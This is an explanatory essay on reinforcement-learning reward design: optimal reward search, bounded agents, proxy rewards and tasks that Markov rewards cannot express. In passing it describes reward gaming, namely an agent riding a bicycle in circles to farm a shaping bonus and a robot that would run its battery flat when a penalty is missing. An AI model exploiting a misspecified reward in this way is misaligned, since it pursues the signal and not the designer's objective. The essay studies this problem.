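# Why the best reward function for a complex task may have no closed form, and how rewards are learned instead

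## Reward functions, the designer's objective and the meaning of "closed form"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have used this method to play board games, control robot arms and refine language models after their initial training. In every case, somebody has to decide which events earn reward and how much. That rule is called the reward function. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) ranks its design alongside the learning algorithm as a practical challenge.

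The designer also has an objective, which is the standard for judging the finished agent, such as whether it wins games or drives well. The objective covers the agent's whole behaviour and exists even if nobody can write it down. Sometimes the reward function and the objective are the same. Most of the difficulty in reward design comes from tasks where they cannot be the same, or where the designer gets better results by making them different.

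### A robot that collects cans

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there.

Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. In both states it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low it can also return to base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, the robot receives a reward of −3, and somebody rescues it and fully recharges it.

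The chapter leaves the remaining quantities as symbols, so this example assumes simple values. On average, searching yields 2 cans and waiting yields 1. Searching with a high battery leaves it high half the time and low the other half. Searching with a low battery drains it completely half the time and otherwise leaves it low.

A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. For this robot, a cautious policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, while a reckless policy is to always search.

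To compare them, one needs a total. The robot works indefinitely, so a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. The standard remedy is a discount factor, written γ, which shrinks later rewards. The discounted total is the return:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a can collected on the next step counts in full, and a can collected ten steps after that counts about 0.35. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Each value equals the reward expected immediately plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands, a relation known as the Bellman equation. For the cautious policy this means:

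$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low})\,]$$

$$v(\text{low}) = 0 + 0.9\,v(\text{high})$$

Solving the two equations gives about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. The same calculation for the reckless policy gives 8.75 and 6.25. With these numbers, no policy beats the cautious one.

Suppose the designer forgets about rescues and enters 0 instead of −3. The cautious policy keeps its values, since that robot never runs flat. The reckless policy's values rise to 15.5 and 14.5, making it the best available, because a dead battery now amounts to a free recharge. An agent that learned this reward perfectly would repeatedly run itself flat. Under the original reward, it would score 8.75 from a full battery, compared with 13.8 for the cautious policy. The exact size of the penalty matters much less than its presence, because any penalty above about 0.76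 makes the cautious policy best. A designer who wrote −1 or −30 would therefore get the same behaviour from an agent able to find the best policy.

### Two jobs for one number

The can robot's reward function both expressed what the designer wanted and provided the signal from which the agent learned. In the doctoral dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) observes that standard practice uses one function for both purposes, and argues that a designer can often do better with two separate functions.

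One of Sorg's examples is a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. The obvious reward is a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss. This matches the objective, but it arrives only once per game, after dozens of moves, and the learning algorithm has to work out which moves deserved the credit. A bonus for taking the opponent's queen might help by giving the agent something to learn from earlier in the game, even though the designer doesn't value taking queens for its own sake.

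Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also uses chess as an example but gives the opposite advice. The agent should earn reward only for winning, since with a bonus for captures it might find ways to take pieces and still lose the game. Knowledge of how to win belongs instead in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment in which a bonus caused a similar failure. Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent riding a bicycle extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

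Both positions can be right, because they suit different agents. Rewarding only the win works for an agent with enough experience and computing power to learn from a rare signal. Sorg's argument is about bounded agents, which can't reach the best possible policy because their time, memory, model or planning is limited. Such an agent can win less often with the faithful reward than with an unfaithful one. Whatever reward is used in training, the designer should still count wins, to detect a queen bonus that makes the agent lose more games. Current work also separates the designer's objective from the reward. In *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, one function scores the trained policy against the designer's instruction, and the reward is whichever one produces the policy with the highest score.

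Sorg's other example is a self-driving car, where the designer has no wins to count. A first attempt at a reward might punish crashes and reward arrival. The designer must then decide whether to punish speeding, driving on the shoulder or changing lanes too often. If the reward has no penalty for driving on the shoulder, the car could learn to drive there. The learning algorithm would be working correctly, and the fault would be in the reward the designer wrote. The can robot's reward had the same fault when it lacked a rescue penalty, but one more line would have fixed it. People have so many expectations about driving that they tend to notice them only when a car violates one. Sorg sets this difficulty aside and assumes that designers understand their own preferences.

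Research on autonomous driving suggests that this assumption is generous. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks for reward functions to earlier work in the field and found near-universal flaws. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe trial and error as the common method, even among experts. In their procedure, the designer starts with loose aims, asks why each one matters, and then looks for something measurable. For example, "drive safely" becomes fewer collisions, which in turn becomes peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The result is a proxy reward, which stands in for an objective nobody can compute or state. This proxy is reasonable but imperfect, because acceleration spikes both in a crash and in an emergency stop that prevents one. *Consequentialist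 Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) builds its formal model around this gap, with one reward function for the designer's preferences and another, only approximately equal to it, for the agent to optimise.

The chess designer can score any finished game but does not know which training signal will produce the most wins. A search with more computing power may well find a better one. The driving designer cannot write the scoring rule, so a search would have no score to compare rewards by, however much computing power it used.

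### What "closed form" means

Mathematicians often use the phrase "closed form" but rarely define it. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, call the notion "virtually devoid of rigor". In the strict sense, a closed form is an expression with finitely many symbols, built from an agreed set of operations and functions, such as arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms. The total area under the curve exp(−x²) has the closed form √π. An infinite sum does not normally qualify.

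Whether a number has a closed form depends on the agreed set of operations and functions. The equation x·eˣ = 1 has a solution near 0.567. If the set holds only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, the solution has no closed form (assuming Schanuel's conjecture in number theory). If the set also includes the Lambert W function, where W(x) is defined as the solution y of y·eʸ = x, the solution is W(1), which Borwein and Crandall consider a splendid closed form.

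The can robot has a closed form on any definition. Write r for the average haul of a search and α for the chance that a high battery stays high. The value of a full battery under the cautious policy is then

$$v(\text{high}) = \frac{r}{1 - \gamma\alpha - \gamma^2(1-\alpha)}$$

which comes to 2/0.145, or 13.8, with the numbers above. Anyone who has the task description can work it out on paper.

Closed forms are rare in one precise sense. There are too many real numbers to put in a numbered list, which is possible for the finite expressions in a fixed alphabet. Almost every number therefore lacks a closed form, however generous the agreed set, and Borwein and Crandall make this point about their own very broad class. The same holds for reward functions if rewards may be any real numbers. But the counting argument matters little to a designer, who can round the rewards. With finitely many states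 and rewards of a few decimal places, any reward function fits in a table, which is itself a finite expression. By the strict definition, every such reward function has a closed form, including those that nobody would have guessed.

A looser sense of "closed form" is more useful for reward design. A reward has a closed form in this sense if the designer can write a short explicit formula or program for it from the task description alone, without searching, training or collecting human data. Examples are a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or −1 for every step spent in a maze.

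Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supply a reward that does not. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The objective, which they call fitness, rises by one for every time step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, which makes four combinations, and considered 3,240 ways of filling in the four numbers. They estimated the average fitness of each by simulating learning agents over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

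| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An optimal reward function is the one, out of a stated set, under which a given agent in a given environment scores highest on the designer's objective. One must exist in this experiment, because only 3,240 reward functions were scored and at least one of them has the highest score. It consists of four numbers, but they can't be derived from the task description. A designer could infer from the description that thirst should be penalized, and every reward function that beat the best one ignoring thirst did penalize it, but the designer couldn't infer how large the penalty should be. Fitness peaked when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone, and only a narrow range around that figure did well. Some reward functions that put more weight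 on thirst kept the agent much better hydrated but lowered its fitness.

The position of that peak depends on the task and on how often the agent tries random actions, how quickly it revises its estimates, and how long it lives. Singh and colleagues found the peak by running the agent. Their experiment does not rule out deriving the value of 0.04 by hand, but a derivation would have to predict how an agent that acts partly at random learns, and a different agent might need a new derivation.

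### Four questions about a reward

The use of reward functions rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Whether the hypothesis helps with a particular task depends on four questions.

1. Does any reward express the task? Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone, and they show that for some tasks no reward based only on the current state will do. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which conditions a designer's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Those conditions have a price: as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, they leave out goals that involve outcomes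 nobody can rank against each other.

2. Can the designer write it? A suitable reward may exist and still have no closed form in the looser sense, like the four numbers for hunger and thirst.

3. Can a search find it? Two yes-or-no features gave a table of four cells, few enough for exhaustive trial. Twenty such features would give more than a million cells. Sorg expects designers in practice to settle for an approximation to the optimal reward.

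4. Can anyone state the objective itself? Singh and colleagues could rank their 3,240 candidates because fitness was a simple count. A designer who wants a car to drive well has no such count.

Value learning addresses tasks where the answer to the last question is no. The system infers the objective from evidence, such as the behaviour of experts or people's choices between outcomes, instead of being given a fixed formula to maximise.

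## The optimal reward problem

The four numbers for hunger and thirst came out of a search: of all the rewards on a list, which one makes this agent score highest by the designer's standard? Singh and colleagues stated that question in general form, and Sorg calls it the optimal reward problem. In Sorg's notation it reads

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

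In the formula, M is the environment, and G is everything about the agent except its reward, including its learning algorithm and settings, memory, and planning. G(R) is the agent with reward R, and running it in M produces a history h, the full record of what the agent observed and did. The symbol ~ means that h is a random draw, since both the agent and the environment can involve chance. R_O is the designer's reward, which directly transcribes the objective, such as 1 per meal. U adds up R_O along the history to give the designer's score, and 𝔼 averages that score over possible histories. 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider, and arg max selects the one with the highest average score.

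The reward function R appears only inside the agent G, so changing R changes what the agent does but not how its behavior is scored. Standard practice amounts to setting R equal to R_O, the reward function used for scoring.

The original version also averages over environments because Singh and colleagues had evolution in mind, and an animal inherits its sense of reward before it knows where it will live. This second average makes no formal difference because, as Sorg points out, a distribution over environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins by selecting one of them at random.

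### What the definition guarantees

Let J(R) be the average score in the formula. By definition, J(R\*) ≥ J(R) for every R in 𝓡. If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward, R_O, then J(R\*) ≥ J(R_O), so the optimal reward does at least as well as the designer's.

This proof holds for any environment and any agent, however badly the agent learns. If 𝓡 is infinite, it may have no best member, only rewards whose performance approaches an upper bound without reaching it. In that case R_O also falls short of the bound, so some other reward in the set performs better.

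The proof makes few assumptions, so its guarantee is weak. The best reward may only tie with R_O. The guarantee also applies to true averages, but a designer has only estimates from a limited number of simulated lives, so a reward may get the highest estimate by luck and actually be worse than R_O. The proof also doesn't account for the computation needed for the search.

It also doesn't constrain what R\* looks like. In an extreme case described by Sorg, the designer can choose any policy π and set the reward to 0 when the agent does what π prescribes and −1 when it does anything else. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead will then follow π exactly. If π is the best possible policy, no other reward function can beat this one, but the designer had to know the best policy to write it, and finding that policy was the agent's job. The problem is therefore interesting only when 𝓡 is restricted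 to simpler rewards.

### Water, boxes and fish

The hungry and thirsty agent learned by Q-learning, a method that recurs in most of these experiments. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, estimating the return from taking that action there. After each step it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

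Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The agent then takes the action with the highest entry, except that with a small probability ε it acts at random to explore.

Singh and colleagues moved the food and water to new random corners for each simulated life. Eating held off hunger for one step, while thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step after a drink. The crudest of the 3,240 candidate rewards gave the agent a positive number when it was not hungry and zero otherwise, and even the best of these did very poorly. This is likely because the entries in the agent's table start close to zero. If a step without food also gives zero reward, actions the agent has tried look no worse than actions it hasn't, so it wanders. A small negative reward for hunger fixes this, because fruitless actions soon look slightly worse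 than untried ones.

Many rewards that also depended on thirst did better still, and they led throughout the 75,000 steps. The best of them had a thirst penalty of 0.04, and under it the agent learned to shuttle between food and water. The reward reflected a fact common to all the lives, that a thirsty agent can't eat. It didn't encode where the water was, so the agent learned the route in each life.

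A second experiment replaced the water with two boxes. A closed box holds food, but once opened it stays half-open for only one step, and the food escapes if the agent doesn't eat it then. The researchers tried about 54,000 rewards based on hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so it could not score during that half. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same framework by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives the winning reward in full. The agent received −0.05 for each step it was hungry, but only −0.01 if a box was half-open. That difference was enough to make the agent open boxes for no immediate benefit, and when food finally appeared it began eating at close to its full rate. With the best direct transcription of the objective, the agent had to start learning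 about boxes at that point. The balance was again delicate, as some rewards led the agent to keep both boxes open even more of the time but eat less.

Fish-or-Bait, from Sorg's dissertation, is the most revealing of these small worlds. One corner of a six-by-six grid has an endless supply of worms and another has an endless supply of fish, with walls in between. The agent can eat a worm, which the designer values at 0.04, or carry it to the other corner and use it to catch a fish, worth 1.0. Staying with the worms earns at most 0.04 per step, so fishing pays better once the agent can make the round trip in under 25 steps. But the agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish and very few to learn to eat worms.

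Sorg let the reward depend only on what the agent had just eaten (a fish, a worm or nothing), tried 39 values for each case, and repeated the search for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The designer's own reward got a fair chance too. For each lifetime Sorg added whatever constant to all three of its values worked best, which preserves the ranking of fish over bait but can improve exploration. The best rewards followed this pattern:

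| Lifetime in steps | Reward for bait | Reward for fish | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None | Bait |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Bait |
| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

For lifetimes in the middle range, the best reward function reverses the designer's ranking. The designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm, yet the agent scores highest by the designer's measure when its own reward for eating fish is negative. An agent with that lifetime could learn to fish, but it would die before its catch made up for the time spent learning, so the best reward keeps it from trying. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward is positive for fish and negative for worms, and the penalty stops the agent from eating worms when it should be learning to fish.

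For lifetimes under 26,000 steps, the agent with the best reward always had a small lead over the agent with the designer's own reward. Between 26,000 and 40,000 steps, the agent with the best reward was ahead by fishing, while the other still ate worms. The agent with the designer's reward switched to fishing only when lifetimes reached 40,000 steps, and it trailed by about 450 points in longer lifetimes.

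The agent's lifetime can be treated as part of the environment or as part of the objective (score only the first 25,000 steps), so the experiment shows that R\* depends on both. R\* also depends on the agent's settings. The more often the agent acts at random, the longer its lifetime must be before the best reward switches to favouring fishing, because it may randomly eat the bait while carrying it. The agent has six possible actions, so if carrying the bait takes ten steps, the bait survives about 85 per cent of trips when one action in ten is random and about 42 per cent when half are.

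The best reward can change abruptly when the task changes only slightly. Lengthening the agent's life by 4 per cent, from 25,000 to 26,000 steps, flips the sign of two of the three numbers in the best reward. A designer who made only a slight adjustment to the best reward for the shorter life would end up far from the best reward for the longer one.

The best reward can also change as the agent learns. In a worked example from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the designer recomputes the reward to suit the agent's current policy. While the agent still picks actions at random, the reward gives the worst action the maximum penalty and all the others the maximum bonus. Once the agent has stopped choosing the worst action, the next reward penalises the two worst, and so on.

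### Why the gain comes from the agent's limits

Suppose an agent has no limits in a given environment, meaning that when it receives R_O, it scores as highly on average as any policy could. Replacing R_O with R\* can only change its policy, and no other policy scores higher. The guarantee rules out a lower score, so the agent scores the same with either reward. Separate rewards can therefore help only agents that fall short of the best possible behaviour.

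Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how many steps ahead an agent plans. The agent forages in a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. From the worst position, the agent must plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. If it plans fewer steps ahead and uses the designer's own reward, it often finds no reward within that range and moves at random.

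The alternative reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, and returning to it after fifty steps earns 0.98. With this bonus, an agent that can't see a worm searches the corridors systematically. The researchers tuned the weight of the bonus for each planning depth. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent doesn't plan and so ignores its reward, or at depth 8 and beyond, where the designer's own reward already produced perfect foraging. At the depths in between it helped a good deal, and at some of them the agent with the tuned reward did as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with the designer's reward.

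Next they gave the agent unlimited planning depth but hid the worm until the agent was standing on it. The agent's model of the world didn't keep track of which corridors it had just checked. The agent predicted food at spots where it had eaten before and kept going back to them.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Unlimited planning, designer's own reward | 0.01 |
| Random actions | 6 |
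| Unlimited planning, best reward found | 75 |
| Agent that keeps track of where the worm could be | 115 |

Unlimited planning on a wrong model was far worse than no planning. The best reward weighted the bonus for neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating, because the bonus had to outweigh the model's false predictions.

In another test, the agent's path led through a dark room two squares wide, where it couldn't tell the squares apart. With the designer's own reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the far side. A reward with a penalty for places where the model predicts badly made the agent take the long way round and raised its intake from 14 worms per 1,000 steps to 90. In another grid, a fan blew the agent backwards in a way its model could not represent, and the same kind of penalty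 raised intake from 34 to 81.

The researchers then swapped the two tuned rewards between the grids, and each worked almost as well in the other. A version with the weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 also worked almost as well. This is some evidence against what Fish-or-Bait suggested. A reward that corrects a specific flaw in the agent may work in any environment that exposes that flaw, and its weights may not need to be precise. But the researchers tested only two grids, both built to expose the same flaw, and they call the result preliminary.

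The researchers designed all the foraging grids to expose the agent's weakness, so they also used Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. The agent used Q-learning with a coarse approximation instead of a full table. Adding the height of the tip to its reward helped at every level of coarseness except the crudest, and the best reward found was roughly the height minus 0.1 throughout. Improving the reward was often more useful than refining the approximation.

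### Paying for the search

All of these comparisons ignore the computing time needed to find the better reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish two claims. Weak mitigation means that a reward exists which makes a limited agent do better than it would with R_O. Strong mitigation means that finding and using such a reward improves the agent's performance more than spending the same computing time on planning would.

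To test the stronger claim, they built agents that search for a reward while acting, dividing a fixed time budget between the two. On a small foraging grid, dividing the time worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to spend all of it on deeper planning towards R_O. An agent without reward search already acted optimally when it planned eleven steps ahead.

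The approach also worked on Othello, a board game with roughly 10²⁸ positions on the full-size board. With identical planning settings, an agent that learned its reward could take nearly twice as long per move as one that didn't. Given equal time, it still performed better, even though it simulated fewer games and looked less far ahead in each. Both agents played 30,000 games per trial against the same fixed opponent, so the learned reward may partly reflect that opponent's habits.

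Strong mitigation also failed in some cases. In a task where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, an agent that searched for one reward to use throughout did badly because no candidate was very useful in every situation. An agent that chose its reward according to the situation did well when it had an accurate model of the task but badly when it had to learn the model as it went.

### Whether a strong enough agent needs a separate reward

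The problem could be temporary. An unlimited agent gains nothing from R\*, so as agents improve, the designer could write R_O, wait for better hardware and skip the search. Sorg concedes that a separate reward can add less when the designer has more freedom in choosing the agent. In the foraging experiment with a hidden worm, improving the agent's memory gave 115 worms per 1,000 steps, while improving its reward gave 75. A designer who is able to build the better agent should therefore do so.

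The argument depends on what "strong enough" means, which varies with the task. Looking eight steps ahead is unlimited foresight in a grid of nine squares but very little in Othello. The crossover at 0.22 milliseconds was measured on one small grid with 2012 hardware. When Bratman and colleagues used a larger grid and a different planner, the crossover came at about 8 milliseconds. Faster hardware moves an agent past the crossover on existing tasks, but designers tend to use the new capacity for harder ones.

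Strength in one respect also doesn't make up for weakness in another. The agent with unlimited planning but no memory of the corridors caught almost nothing. A learning agent is further limited by its experience, which computing power alone can't supply, because it has to learn about its environment by acting in it. In Fish-or-Bait, the agent had a limited number of steps in which to learn to fish. A faster processor would not have given it more steps, though a better learning algorithm would have helped up to a point.

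The objection also assumes that the designer can write R_O down. Where the agent has only a proxy reward, as in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, making the agent stronger would bring it closer to the best policy for the proxy.

No general formula for R\* is known for agents with limits. Sorg derives one family of exploration bonuses with proven guarantees, but the theory doesn't determine how large the bonus should be, and the dissertation leaves the search for cases with an exact solution to future work.

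### Habituation and comparison in human happiness

The same problem arises in the evolution of animals. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an animal that understood the world perfectly would do best if it wanted only descendants. Real animals understand much less, so they do better if they want food and sex directly.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, applied this reasoning to two familiar sources of discontent. People get used to good fortune, and they measure what they have against what they think they should have. The researchers gave Q-learning agents a reward with a term for each:

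$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,[\,r - Q(s,a)\,] + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

The objective reward r is 1 for each step spent at the food. The second term subtracts what the agent has come to expect, which models habituation. The third subtracts a fixed aspiration level ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most objective reward over a lifetime, and they treated f itself as the agent's momentary happiness, a simplification they acknowledge. These were the average lifetime scores on a seven-by-seven grid:

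| Setting | Objective reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moved to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, each visit to an empty square yields −0.95, so the square's value in the agent's table soon becomes negative, while unvisited squares stay at zero. The agent therefore keeps moving to new squares until it finds food. Without the comparison term, visited empty squares have the same value as unvisited ones, and the agent wanders without direction.

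Habituation is useful when the food moves. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 has sat at the food long enough for its estimates to settle. Under the objective reward alone, the value of staying there is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With comparison to an aspiration level of 0.95, each step yields only 0.05, and the value is 5. Adding habituation at full weight lowers it to about 1.04. Now the food disappears. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent with both comparison and habituation needs seven more steps on the empty square before its estimate falls below zero, while the agent with comparison alone needs 52. After 52 steps, the agent with only the objective reward still values the empty square at about 95, and it stays there.

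The gain from adding habituation to comparison (2,846 against 2,669) is modest, given that individual scores had standard deviations of over 500. In one version of a larger grid with scarcer food, each meal sent the agent back to its starting square. An agent with comparison alone came to value that square so negatively that it began to avoid the food. Habituation prevented this, because when an agent's expectations are very low, even an ordinary empty square exceeds them. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life also prevented it.

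The best-performing agents were usually not the happiest. Agents with very low aspirations were content with empty squares and rarely found food. Very high aspirations made agents very unhappy and lowered their scores.

These results support an evolutionary explanation only if real brains have weaknesses like those of the simulated agents, which explored mainly by chance. The same study compared aspiration levels with a standard exploration method in a simpler task, where agents chose repeatedly among ten slot machines with fixed average payouts. The researchers used this task to study aspiration levels that change over a lifetime. The agent with the standard method, which favours machines it has tried less often, scored 4,876. The best agent with an aspiration level scored 4,796, and the agent with only the objective reward scored 4,384. When the ten machines were almost equally good, having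 an aspiration level no longer raised the score. The agents with aspirations chose the best machine about as often as the agent without them, and were less happy throughout.

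## Tasks that no reward function can express exactly

Every search described so far began with a score, such as the number of worms eaten, so at least one reward function (the score itself) matched the objective. A designer may instead begin with a description of which ways of acting are acceptable, and there may be no reward function that fits it. Whether one exists doesn't depend on the agent's limits, so we assume from here on that the agent can find the best policy for any reward.

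Abel and colleagues, whose designer Alice has to convey a task to the learner Bob, consider three forms the task could take.

- Alice can give a set of acceptable policies. A reward realises this task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.
- She can give an ordering of policies, with the great above the good and the good above the bad. The values must follow her order.
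- She can give an ordering of trajectories, which are records of states and actions over a fixed number of steps. She might most want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps and, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty. The returns must follow her order.

They consider only Markov rewards, where each step's reward depends on that step's state, action and next state, not on anything earlier. Their policies are deterministic, with one fixed action in each state.

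If Alice wants one particular policy, she can easily write a reward for it by penalising every departure, as in Sorg's extreme case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this too weak a test of whether a reward expresses a task. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

### Two good policies that bring in two bad ones

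Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward realises. An environment with two rooms, Left and Right, is enough to show this. Bob starts in Left. At each step he takes action 1 or action 2, and either one moves him to the other room. He has four policies, 11, 12, 21 and 22, where 12 means taking action 1 in Left and action 2 in Right. Alice wants him to use each action in exactly one room, so she accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

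Suppose some reward makes 12 and 21 both optimal.

1. A policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it visits. Otherwise Bob could switch to something better on arriving there, which would raise the value at the start. Both policies visit both rooms, so both earn the highest possible value, v\*, in each room.
2. Policy 12 takes action 1 in Left and policy 21 takes action 2 there, so both actions are optimal in Left. By the same reasoning both are optimal in Right.
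3. For every room s and action a, with s′ as the other room, it follows that

$$v^*(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, v^*(s')$$

v\* therefore solves the Bellman equation for all four policies. With γ below 1, each policy's Bellman equation has only one solution, so policies 11 and 22 also have the value v\* and are optimal.

Alice might settle for less and let the two good policies differ in value, as long as both beat the bad ones. That fails as well. From Left, the policy that takes action a in Left and b in Right has the value

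$$v(ab) = \frac{r(\text{Left},a) + \gamma\, r(\text{Right},b)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and therefore v(12) + v(21) = v(11) + v(22). Two policies can't both be worse than two others if the pairs have the same sum. The top line of the fraction is the return of a two-step trajectory, so the same sum rules out the corresponding ordering of trajectories.

Allowing good policies to differ in value does help with some tasks. Suppose Alice rejects only 22. Because of the sum, she can't give the other three policies equal values without giving 22 the same value. But a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives 22 the lowest value.

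In a more natural example from Abel and colleagues, Bob should always move in the same direction on a grid, and Alice doesn't mind which. Four policies are acceptable, but no Markov reward can make all four worth more than every other policy. Their proofs use the fact that any policy can be turned into the same optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. If every acceptable policy is worth more than every unacceptable one, changes that start from an acceptable policy never leave the acceptable set. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in one state. No such chain exists here, because any two of the four policies, such as "always north" and "always east", differ in every square.

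### Random tasks and changing environments

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, for each setting they tried. They tested each task with a linear program that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each task had two acceptable policies.

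In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. More tasks had one when the researchers let the acceptable policies differ in value. Fewer did when a task had more acceptable policies, or when those policies differed in more states, as expected from the argument about chains. The researchers warn that these trends may not hold in other environments. Designers also don't choose tasks at random, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often they would run into the problem.

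A designer who knows the task but not the environment may also find that no single reward function works in every possible environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which Bob moves from the start to room A or room B with equal probability. In the first, action 1 keeps him in his current room and action 2 moves him to the other. In the second, the effects are reversed. Alice, the designer, wants Bob to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In the first environment he then ends up in A, so she can give a reward of 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B. In the second he ends up in B and she needs the opposite reward, so no reward based on the room alone works in both.

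This example works only if the reward ignores the action, because a reward that also depends on the action can favour action 1 in A and action 2 in B. Skalse and Abate prove a result without that restriction, using the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting state. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest, but the list may be wrong in another environment. They prove that tasks of this kind, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does, have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward for all of them. The exceptions are tasks where this dependence doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Writing a new list for each environment is a poor solution, because the designer would need the knowledge of the environment that the agent was supposed to learn.

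### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues, who worked out when the reward hypothesis holds, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions come from the theory of expected utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
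- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B still does so after mixing each with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u whose expected value ranks every gamble. The change in u at each step can then serve as the agent's reward. But computing that change can require the entire history, so this reward is not generally Markov.

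The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, closes the gap. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The condition requires the difference in utility between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), the rule for adding up discounted rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, though the discount may have to vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had also found that some preferences need two numbers at each step, a reward and a multiplier for later rewards.

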